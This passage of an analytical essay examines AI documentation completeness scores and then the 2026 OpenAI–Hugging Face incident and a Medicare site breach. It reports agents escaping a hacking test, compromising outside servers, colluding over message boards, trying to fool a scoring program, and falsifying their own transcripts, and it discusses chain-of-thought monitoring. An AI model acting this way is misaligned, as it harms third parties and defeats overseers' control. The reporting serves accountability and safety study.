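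There is a good case for leaving the details to developers. Singer and colleagues point out that the companies have much of the technical expertise, and that AI changes so quickly that legislators who act too early may entrench policies that don't work. A law that named particular tests in 2025 might by now require developers to run tests that every new model passes or every new model fails, so the results would be uninformative. Developers that choose their own methods may also find better ones, which others can copy.

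But the same report describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and vague frameworks generate very little. If one developer promises "rigorous testing" and another promises "robust evaluation", nobody can compare the two or tell later whether either kept its promise. The companies' expertise is a reason to let them choose the tests, but they should still have to state specifically what they chose.

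A reasonable compromise would prescribe the kind of commitment and leave its substance to the developer. For each catastrophic risk, a framework could name the tests, the result that would stop a release, the person who makes the decision, and when that person may make an exception. Developers could still set different thresholds, replace outdated tests, and redact details that would help an attacker. An outsider would then have a fair chance of noticing a broken promise. New York's office may be able to require this by rule, since the law there already calls for detail. California would probably have to amend SB 53, unless a court found that a sufficiently vague framework doesn't "describe" the developer's approach.

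## Scoring model documentation for completeness

California and the EU list the topics a document must cover, but someone still has to check what developers wrote. Researchers often do this with a completeness score. They list the facts a document should contain, decide what counts as including each one, give each a weight, and add up the credit. The scores are easy to compare across companies, but they mostly measure coverage, so a document with a high score may still lack information that someone needs to make a decision.

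### Building a score

Suppose the weights *w* add up to 100 and the credit *c* for each item runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Then

score = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

The items scored usually come from laws, guidelines or earlier documentation frameworks. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compiled 43 ethical requirements, mainly from 26 guidelines on AI and ethics, and recorded which of them appeared in ten model cards. They marked each requirement only as "present" or "absent", so one vague sentence about test results would count as much as ten pages. One researcher did most of the work in each round. All ten cards had something about the quality of the data, training or results, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time.

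A more elaborate score comes from software security. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets, along with its license and links to its source code. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool from the software security organization OWASP that reads a model's public page, fills in as many fields as it can and scores the result. The credit in each category is the share of fields the tool filled.

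| Category | Weight | Average share of fields filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as the file's format and serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as the supplier and main purpose | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts, such as name, version and license | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card, such as datasets, limitations and safety risks | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to papers, code and other sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

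These points add up to about 57. The tool then deducts 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, or 20% if four or more are, and a further 5% if at least five important fields are missing. These deductions bring the average down to 54.3. Every model got the full 20 points for the required fields, which are formalities, and no model scored below 46.6, even those with little documentation.

### Placeholders and missed facts

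Nearly all of the 97,940 files had a model description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that went beyond placeholder text. The tool gave credit for the field either way.

The tool probably also missed information that was there. It didn't find a statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe because model cards on Hugging Face often have a section with that name. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields get filled. They checked 100 files against the tool's own score reports, which confirmed that they had recorded the scores correctly but didn't test whether the tool had read the model pages correctly.

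In *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang tried to give more credit for detail. They reviewed the documentation of five frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, compared with the 32,000 cards that Liang and colleagues analyzed in 2024. For the 100 cards, Mamirov and colleagues classified each of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how a model arrives at its outputs. The documents used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a program that looked for standard headings would miss a lot.

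Mamirov and colleagues then automated the scoring. For each item, a program searches the web for a model's public documentation, three language models each assign one of the same three labels, and the majority label is used. The scoring table has 36 items, although the number given in the text is 23, and 45 of the 100 points are for safety tests and critical risks such as help with weapons. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Documenting deceptive behavior was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points.

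The paper doesn't report how often the three language models agreed, so a "detailed" label may have come from a unanimous vote or a 2–1 vote. The weights are also debatable. A description of the model's architecture is worth four points, while the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, are worth one.

Judgments of importance can be very unstable. In a study of medical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to grade how much particular facts mattered. The models' agreement was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written guide to the grades, agreement was 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and a different set of facts.

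### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

xAI's 80% looks very different beside its score in the latest edition of the best-known index, also from December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave the company 14 out of 100. The two studies looked at different versions of its Grok model, but the choice of items probably matters more. The Index devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to the resources used to build a model, such as data, labor and computing power, and xAI earned at most three of those. Nearly half the points in the *Atlas* are for safety topics, to which xAI's documentation devotes much of its space.

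Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question, and all carry equal weight. Seven of the 13 companies wrote reports on themselves for the Index. For the other six, the researchers assembled reports from public sources with the help of an AI agent. For each company, the agent found useful information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and it missed information they had found on an average of eight. A score based on a single search can therefore be too low because the searcher overlooked a page.

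Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and they agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. This is good, but some agreement is expected by chance. The average score at that stage was about 31, and two people who awarded 31% of the points at random would agree 57% of the time. The researchers resolved the 138 disagreements, about 11 per company, by discussion. Even so, small differences between mid-ranked companies, most of which scored between 26 and 46, don't mean much.

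The Index comes closer than the other broad scores to rewarding usefulness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives this as the reason for making several indicators stricter. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". A company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have in the later stages of training. But it can also earn a point for information it lacks, such as how much energy its cloud provider used, if it says so and names the company that has the information. This is more honest than leaving the figure out, but the reader still doesn't learn how much energy the training took.

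The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined, but the fall in the average is weak evidence for this, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the set of companies changed. Some individual cases are stronger evidence, such as AI21 Labs, which published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also predate SB 53 and the AI Office's enforcement powers, so they reflect a time when companies had more choice about what to disclose.

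### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is a standard for reporting on benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. It covers each test in more detail than an index that spans everything from licenses to water use can. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the test's relevance to a real threat, its construction and grading, the effort to bring out the model's full abilities, the results, the comparison with people or another baseline, and the interpretation. Developers can use the standard as a checklist for their own reports, and outsiders can use it to judge those reports.

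Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers independently assessed most of the evaluations, though only one did the initial assessment for Gemini. All three then discussed the results, voted on the few remaining disagreements, and invited the companies to object. The researchers don't give an agreement rate, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments.

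STREAM mainly rewards detail. Each criterion gives partial credit for meeting a minimum and full credit for providing a longer list of details. A developer that withholds details for security reasons can still get credit if an outside party attests to them.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so Reed and colleagues counted 23 in their summary. They found 16 that at least one report met partly or fully, including eight that at least one report met fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and fully describing how the testers had prompted and set up the model. Individual evaluations met far fewer criteria than the reports did collectively. For any one test, the Gemini report met at most five of 19 applicable criteria, even partly, and the Claude report met at most 11 of 23.

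Reed and colleagues did not turn these judgments into a percentage. This makes the companies harder to rank, but it keeps a well-described scoring method from making up for a missing result.

### How a document can score 90% and still mislead

The following example uses invented weights. A developer publishes a card for a chatbot it plans to offer in 12 languages. A reviewer gives full credit for a detailed entry, half credit for a mention and none for an omission.

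| Item | Weight | What the card contains | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, version and architecture | 10 | Full details | 10 |
| Intended and prohibited uses | 15 | Full details | 15 |
| Training data | 15 | Full details | 15 |
| Capability tests | 15 | Scores and methods | 15 |
| Safety tests | 25 | Filter blocked 99% of 2,000 dangerous biology requests, with methods | 25 |
| Known limits of the safeguards | 20 | "Safeguards may be less effective in some languages" | 10 |
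| **Total** | **100** | | **90** |

The developer wrote all 2,000 requests in English. It also ran a smaller test in Portuguese, in which the filter blocked only 60% of requests, but left this result out of the card. The official who decides on the release would refuse it if the filter blocked less than 95% in any language the model is offered in. The official sees 99% and a score of 90 and approves the model, but would have refused it after seeing the Portuguese result.

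The reviewer has followed the rules. The card mentions the problem, and it loses only ten points for the omission even though the item has the second-highest weight. Suppose a competitor with the same filter publishes its Portuguese result but nothing about its training data. Its card gets full credit for describing the limits of its safeguards and none for the data, so it scores 85. The official would rank that card lower, although only that card leads to the right decision.

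Heavier weights wouldn't fix this, and neither would deductions like those in the OWASP tool, which start only when two critical fields are missing. If known limits were worth 40 points and the other items shrank in proportion, the first card would still score 80. The designer could make a few items compulsory, so that a document without them gets no score, but each would have to be narrow enough that the vague sentence didn't satisfy it. "The filter's block rate in each language on offer" would work, but someone has to know before reading the card that language matters. This is the value-of-information problem again, because a fixed weight can't reflect the value of a fact, which depends on the decision.

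### Could an outsider repeat the test?

A stricter test is whether an outsider could use the document to repeat an evaluation. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, asks developers to disclose the model's text-generation settings, how much reasoning and output it was allowed, the testing software and its version, how the test handled long inputs, the exact set of questions, and the number of attempts. Each of these can change a score. For example, a model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. A developer who leaves out the number of attempts could report either figure as the model's score.

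Very few published results meet this standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, papers and company publications. At least one of the basic settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developer's entries included essentially none of these settings and the outsider's included 16.6%. The true figures could be somewhat better, because the database may lack some settings that appear in the original reports.

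Repeating evaluations independently matters because results often differ. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. In about half of the groups where several organizations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues also scored the completeness of each benchmark's documentation, separately from reproducibility, and the median completeness score was 10.7%.

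The Transparency Index counts an evaluation as repeatable only if the developer publishes the code and prompts. Of the 13 companies, 12 published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts for them. Only IBM did so for risk tests, and no company did so for tests of safeguards.

A developer can't sensibly publish every test question about making a biological weapon. Reed and colleagues suggest giving the full details to an independent third party, which can then confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice. They also recommend publishing one sample question with the sensitive parts removed. Readers of the Claude 4 report, for example, couldn't tell whether its private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" required a model to recall facts or to plan.

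### Failed and abandoned tests

An outsider might repeat three successful tests perfectly and never learn that the developer ran ten. A good document would therefore list every test the developer started, including those that failed or were abandoned, and explain why the developer stopped any it abandoned.

Existing scores are weak on this point. *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for evaluation reports, includes the integrity of the process among its six kinds of information. But Reuel and colleagues excluded process decisions, such as pilot runs and commitments made before testing, from their tool because published documents seldom contain evidence of them. They leave these decisions to preregistration, in which a researcher records a plan before seeing the results. A developer could file its list of planned tests with an outside body and explain any test it later dropped or added.

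Automated reviewers seem especially bad at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes in which one note was intact and the other had a single error. They asked language models to score the notes against a transcript of the consultation. When the error was something added or altered, the models gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time, depending on the task setup. When a fact was missing, they did so 50–63% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or having several models vote didn't solve the problem.

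Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. A checklist breaks up the task in a similar way, so a language model should be better at answering "Does this card report a test in Portuguese?" than "Is anything missing?" But Fox and colleagues' models had the transcript, and a member of the public who scores a system card has no comparable record of what happened in testing. An auditor with the developer's logs could use the same method.

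### Whether the evidence supports the conclusion

A document can describe a test accurately and still mislead readers about what the result means. OpenAI's report on o3 included a multiple-choice virology test with one right answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version that required models to pick all the right answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI was hardly concealing anything, since it had stated which version it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method. But the equal scores may have meant only that the easier version could no longer distinguish the two models.

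A missing comparison can have a similar effect. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts took a harder version of one test, so that comparison is rough. Still, a regulator who knows that a model performs about as well as experts could make quite different decisions from one who knows only that it beats earlier models.

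STREAM also asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion, and none of the three reports did this adequately. Without that statement, a developer could call its model low-risk whatever the tests found. A reviewer can also check whether the test questions were in the training data, since a model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. No company in the Transparency Index disclosed this overlap. These checks help a reviewer judge whether the argument is complete, as a safety case requires, and not only whether the document is.

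### The case for checklists

All of these stronger tests are expensive. Repeating an evaluation takes expertise, computing power and often special access, and experts can disagree about what the results mean. The *Atlas* program can score a model's documentation for about six cents, so a regulator could score every model on the market and rescore each one after an update. Scores from the same list are also comparable, which helps a customer who is choosing among 50 models but has time to read the documentation for only three.

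Checklists are hard to dispute, at least when the items are narrow. A company can argue indefinitely about whether its safety tests are convincing, but not about whether it published the test code. This makes checklists suitable for laws and contracts, where a vague standard would invite litigation. Items that use words such as "detailed" lose much of this advantage, because somebody has to judge what is detailed enough.

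Scoring also leads companies to disclose more. After Wan and colleagues sent out initial scores, companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Some published previously unreleased information about how they protect their models from theft. But this depends on companies caring about the score. Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, compared with 14 the year before.

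Completeness scores are probably most useful for finding bad documents. If a card contains no safety tests, nobody can use it to decide whether the model is safe, so a very low score is strong evidence of a problem. A high score is much weaker evidence that a document is good, as the Portuguese example shows. A regulator with a small staff could automatically reject documents with obvious gaps and have its experts review only the ones that look complete.

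## OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their capabilities.

An incident report, unlike a model card, can rarely be complete on the day it comes out, because the company is still working out what happened. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on July 21 and a 37-page technical report on August 26. The same day, an outside team published a 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

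| | First notice, July 21 | OpenAI's technical report, August 26 | Outside analysis, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | No dates for the agents' activity or its discovery | Dated events from April 20 to July 29 | Detailed account of July 8–13, with little on earlier events |
| Scale | No figures | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
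| Cause | Models fixated on solving the test | Cheating that training had rewarded, tasks that may be impossible, persistence, and unplanned contact between agents | Agents with impossible tasks trying to fool the program that scored them |
| Affected parties | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research environment | Also a user account at an unnamed organization and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company | Hugging Face and the Modal customer, with unrelated targets out of scope |
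| Remedies | Five immediate steps, including tighter controls and work with Hugging Face | A plan for security, monitoring, alignment and incident response | Out of scope |

### The first notice and its corrections

OpenAI described the findings in its first notice as preliminary. The notice identified the test, the victim and two models: GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It did not indicate the scale of the incident, but Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

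OpenAI also wrote in the notice that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true, and OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems. But the sentence left out several facts that appear in the August report. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. In late May, an OpenAI team had also seen agents exchanging unauthorized messages and reaching the internet. The people who wrote the notice may not have known about the May activity, so this may have been an honest omission, but readers would have had little reason to suspect that there had been earlier warnings.

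On July 28, OpenAI added a dated update to the same page. OpenAI said that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. In another update the next day, OpenAI announced the outside analysis and the involvement of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company.

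Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends such corrections and argues that changing the claims silently would be the real failure. This seems right. OpenAI left the original wording in place below the updates, so anyone can compare the two. A company that feared embarrassment over every correction would probably wait to publish until it was certain, and other companies would learn about the danger much later.

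Waiting for the full account still left the public without important facts. Four weeks after the notice, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that the public didn't know what OpenAI had asked the agents to do, or whether OpenAI knew that they had attacked other companies.

### What the August report added

The most important additions concern what OpenAI's staff noticed before the attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the agents overloaded that service and caused an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the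 tests on July 7. Agents regained internet access the next day and compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals. OpenAI was less direct. Its technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, used "should" instead of "could". "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, but by writing "should" OpenAI admitted a fault, which a regulator or court would want to know about.

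Neither version explains the decision of June 27. The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the technical report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. The lack of employees' reasoning is probably the more serious gap. The new escalation rules that OpenAI promises may solve the problem if the on-call staff had no rule for when to stop a run, but they may not help much if the staff overrode an existing rule to keep the tests on schedule. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it had responded to the early signals.

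Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found other gaps in the technical report. It is less technical than Hugging Face's own account of the attack, which contains lines of code, and it quotes almost none of the agents' messages to one another, though OpenAI quoted more of them in the companion post. The report also omits the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents, which would show whether they misread their instructions or disregarded them. OpenAI didn't respond when Fortune asked about the prompt. The outside analysis by Wijk and colleagues partly fills this gap. According to them, the instructions made clear that each agent should exploit one specified weakness in a target program, and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach.

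The technical report's list of affected parties is also incomplete. Its section on third parties covers the account at the unnamed organization and the application on Modal, but not the two accounts that agents had only read, which OpenAI had disclosed in July in an earlier, shorter document.

Some of the evidence for the remedies is hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise do so, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten. That could be enough to cause a similar incident, since in July a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

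OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior, so it isn't surprising that they catch it in the incident's records. The report also doesn't give a false alarm rate. Staff who get dozens of false alarms a day may dismiss a real one, much as the on-call staff did on June 27.

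### Two accounts of the motive

In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test, and the technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues disagree. They found that within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they believed it would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. OpenAI also acknowledges this in its companion post, so the two documents it published that day differ somewhat in emphasis.

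The distinction affects the remedy. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have made this less likely by storing the answers more securely. Secure storage wouldn't stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to make it look as if they worked them out themselves.

Impossible tasks are part of both explanations. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. This is probably the report's most useful finding for other companies, because a developer that runs the same test could immediately remove the tasks or give agents a way to report that a task seems broken.

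### What the outside team could study

The outside team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and the extra time changed the findings. On the first visit, the team started with about 80 transcripts, which record individual agents' actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more. On the second, it checked how much of the attack these transcripts covered by taking 15 messages about Hugging Face and looking for the agents that wrote them. It found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the team back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The team estimates that the final set covers slightly over 90% of the activity on the message board.

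Wijk and colleagues discovered on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which they would have missed if they had published after the second. The falsifications were all small and appeared in about 7% of the transcripts. They can't rule out that they missed subtler cases.

OpenAI also limited the scope. It set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had investigated the problem and planned to fix it.

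The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports what METR said a proper investigation needs, shortly before the first visit. Outside researchers should be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The team talked to nine researchers in some depth and eventually got nearly complete transcripts. But it couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and its investigation didn't cover training.

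The volume of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Cotra told Axios the team doesn't believe the model deceived it but has no way to confirm this, and that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The AI agents did make mistakes, and one of them described an agent's plainly malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

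The harshest criticism of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* concerns its independence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the analysis except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the team to quote 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in the private version. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could also punish the team by denying it future access.

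Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and state that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI cut nothing important to those conclusions. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say that nobody could have examined so much data in the time they had without AI help. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

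The defense is convincing on the questions the team answered. The team published a finding about motive that contradicted OpenAI's explanation, and OpenAI gave it more data when it complained that it had too little. The choice of questions is harder to defend, because the team had no mandate to examine the decisions OpenAI's staff made in May and June, the part of the story most likely to embarrass the company. The team also didn't see the technical report before publication, so its work doesn't confirm what OpenAI wrote there about those months. Readers could easily assume that it does, because the two reports were released on the same day and one was by outsiders.

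### Whether the law required a report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
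- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't clearly fit any of these. None of the three accounts mentions an injury or an irreversible disruption. The agents got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they may have seen personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. Hugging Face also had to clean up its systems, but it's debatable whether that counts as serious harm to property.

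The case for reporting is much stronger under the European Commission's guidance, which also treats serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The opposing argument is that the Act lists four kinds of harm, a cyberattack isn't one of them, and the Commission can't add a fifth through non-binding guidance. A developer could also rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing, which the lawyer Barry Scannell cited when he questioned whether the Act covers the escape at all.

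The text of the Act suggests that a later incident could go unreported. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, and Hugging Face was an outside victim. But about 95% of the agents ran on the research prototype. OpenAI's correction of the word "pre-release" may therefore matter legally, because a model that a company never intends to sell is easier to place outside the Act. In the week after the attack, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI. If an unreleased model had done only that, a developer could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report, even though the incident would have revealed much the same danger.

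Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, an incident report must cover:

- the start and end dates, or the best available estimates;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material available that shows the model's role;
- what the developer has done or intends to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do;
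- the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed;
- related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

The initial report must contain everything except the last two items. Its deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
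|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

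OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, so a report on a cybersecurity breach was due by July 25. It apparently met this deadline, since it told the Commission before it told the public on July 21. The deadline depends on what the developer knows, so the missed signals in May and June didn't make the report due earlier, and a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report.

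The public notice of July 21 would not have been an adequate initial report under the Code, because it did not give dates for the incident. The technical report would come much closer to being an adequate final report. It covers the near misses of May and June but omits the inputs, including the prompt that Fortune looked for. OpenAI may have given the AI Office the missing facts in confidence, although news reports in October claimed that the Office had found OpenAI's first documents insufficient and asked for more.

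California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Neither EU nor California rules required OpenAI to publish an account of it, so the public learned about the May and June warnings only because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

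## Incidents reported late or through the wrong channel

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and evaluation runs for other organizations that its agents had affected. It found that in June an agent had broken into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's universal healthcare system. In September, OpenAI reported the break-in to the agency that runs the site, using an inbox for tips from the public. That fall, Google and Anthropic also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

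| | OpenAI: Medicare statistics site | Google: three companies | Anthropic: government websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | June 19 | May | May to August (visa forms), July (police tip) |
| Discovery | By August 12 | By late July, when the evaluator says it told the developers | Late September (police tip) |
| Notice to those affected | September 10 | Google gave no date | Early October (police) |
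| Publication | September 23, by Australia's prime minister | September 18, after a newspaper's inquiry | October 9, by Anthropic |
| What the company said | It wanted more facts first, and should have shared its early findings sooner | Its statement to the press did not address the delay | It withheld names and details to protect vulnerable systems, and at the organizations' request |

### An email to the tip-off inbox

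In November, the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare case. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents, the agent got in around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time. It was still June 18 in California, which is probably why the prime minister and others have used the earlier date.

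OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12. Its email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, and the agency, Services Australia, read it the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. Of the 83 days between the break-in and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI documented the incident and at least 29 passed afterward. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the second period.

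There were further delays inside the government. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. It also reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly disclosed the breach at the United Nations on September 23, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

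The choice of inbox probably affected how the agency responded. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" to an address for vulnerability reports, and Services Australia treated the email as one, first checking whether the weakness was real. People who report vulnerabilities usually haven't accessed the internal system, but OpenAI's agent had. The email looked like a routine tip, but it was a reasonably candid incident report that disclosed this access, including that the agent had read internal files and created a small test file on the server.

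It was also wrong, or at least out of date, about credentials, the passwords and keys that let people or programs into a system. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed any. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI published a statement eighteen days later that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this in between. Still, the correction was urgent, because an agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to change them.

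OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that it was better to give partial information early and to use "all the right channels". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

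The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed how both OpenAI and the government acted. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, although it describes the company's later engagement as constructive. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and that they didn't suit a novel incident like this one. Both criticisms seem fair, but OpenAI's four-week delay was longer than the few days that a better reporting address would have saved.

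### Google and the evaluator's tests

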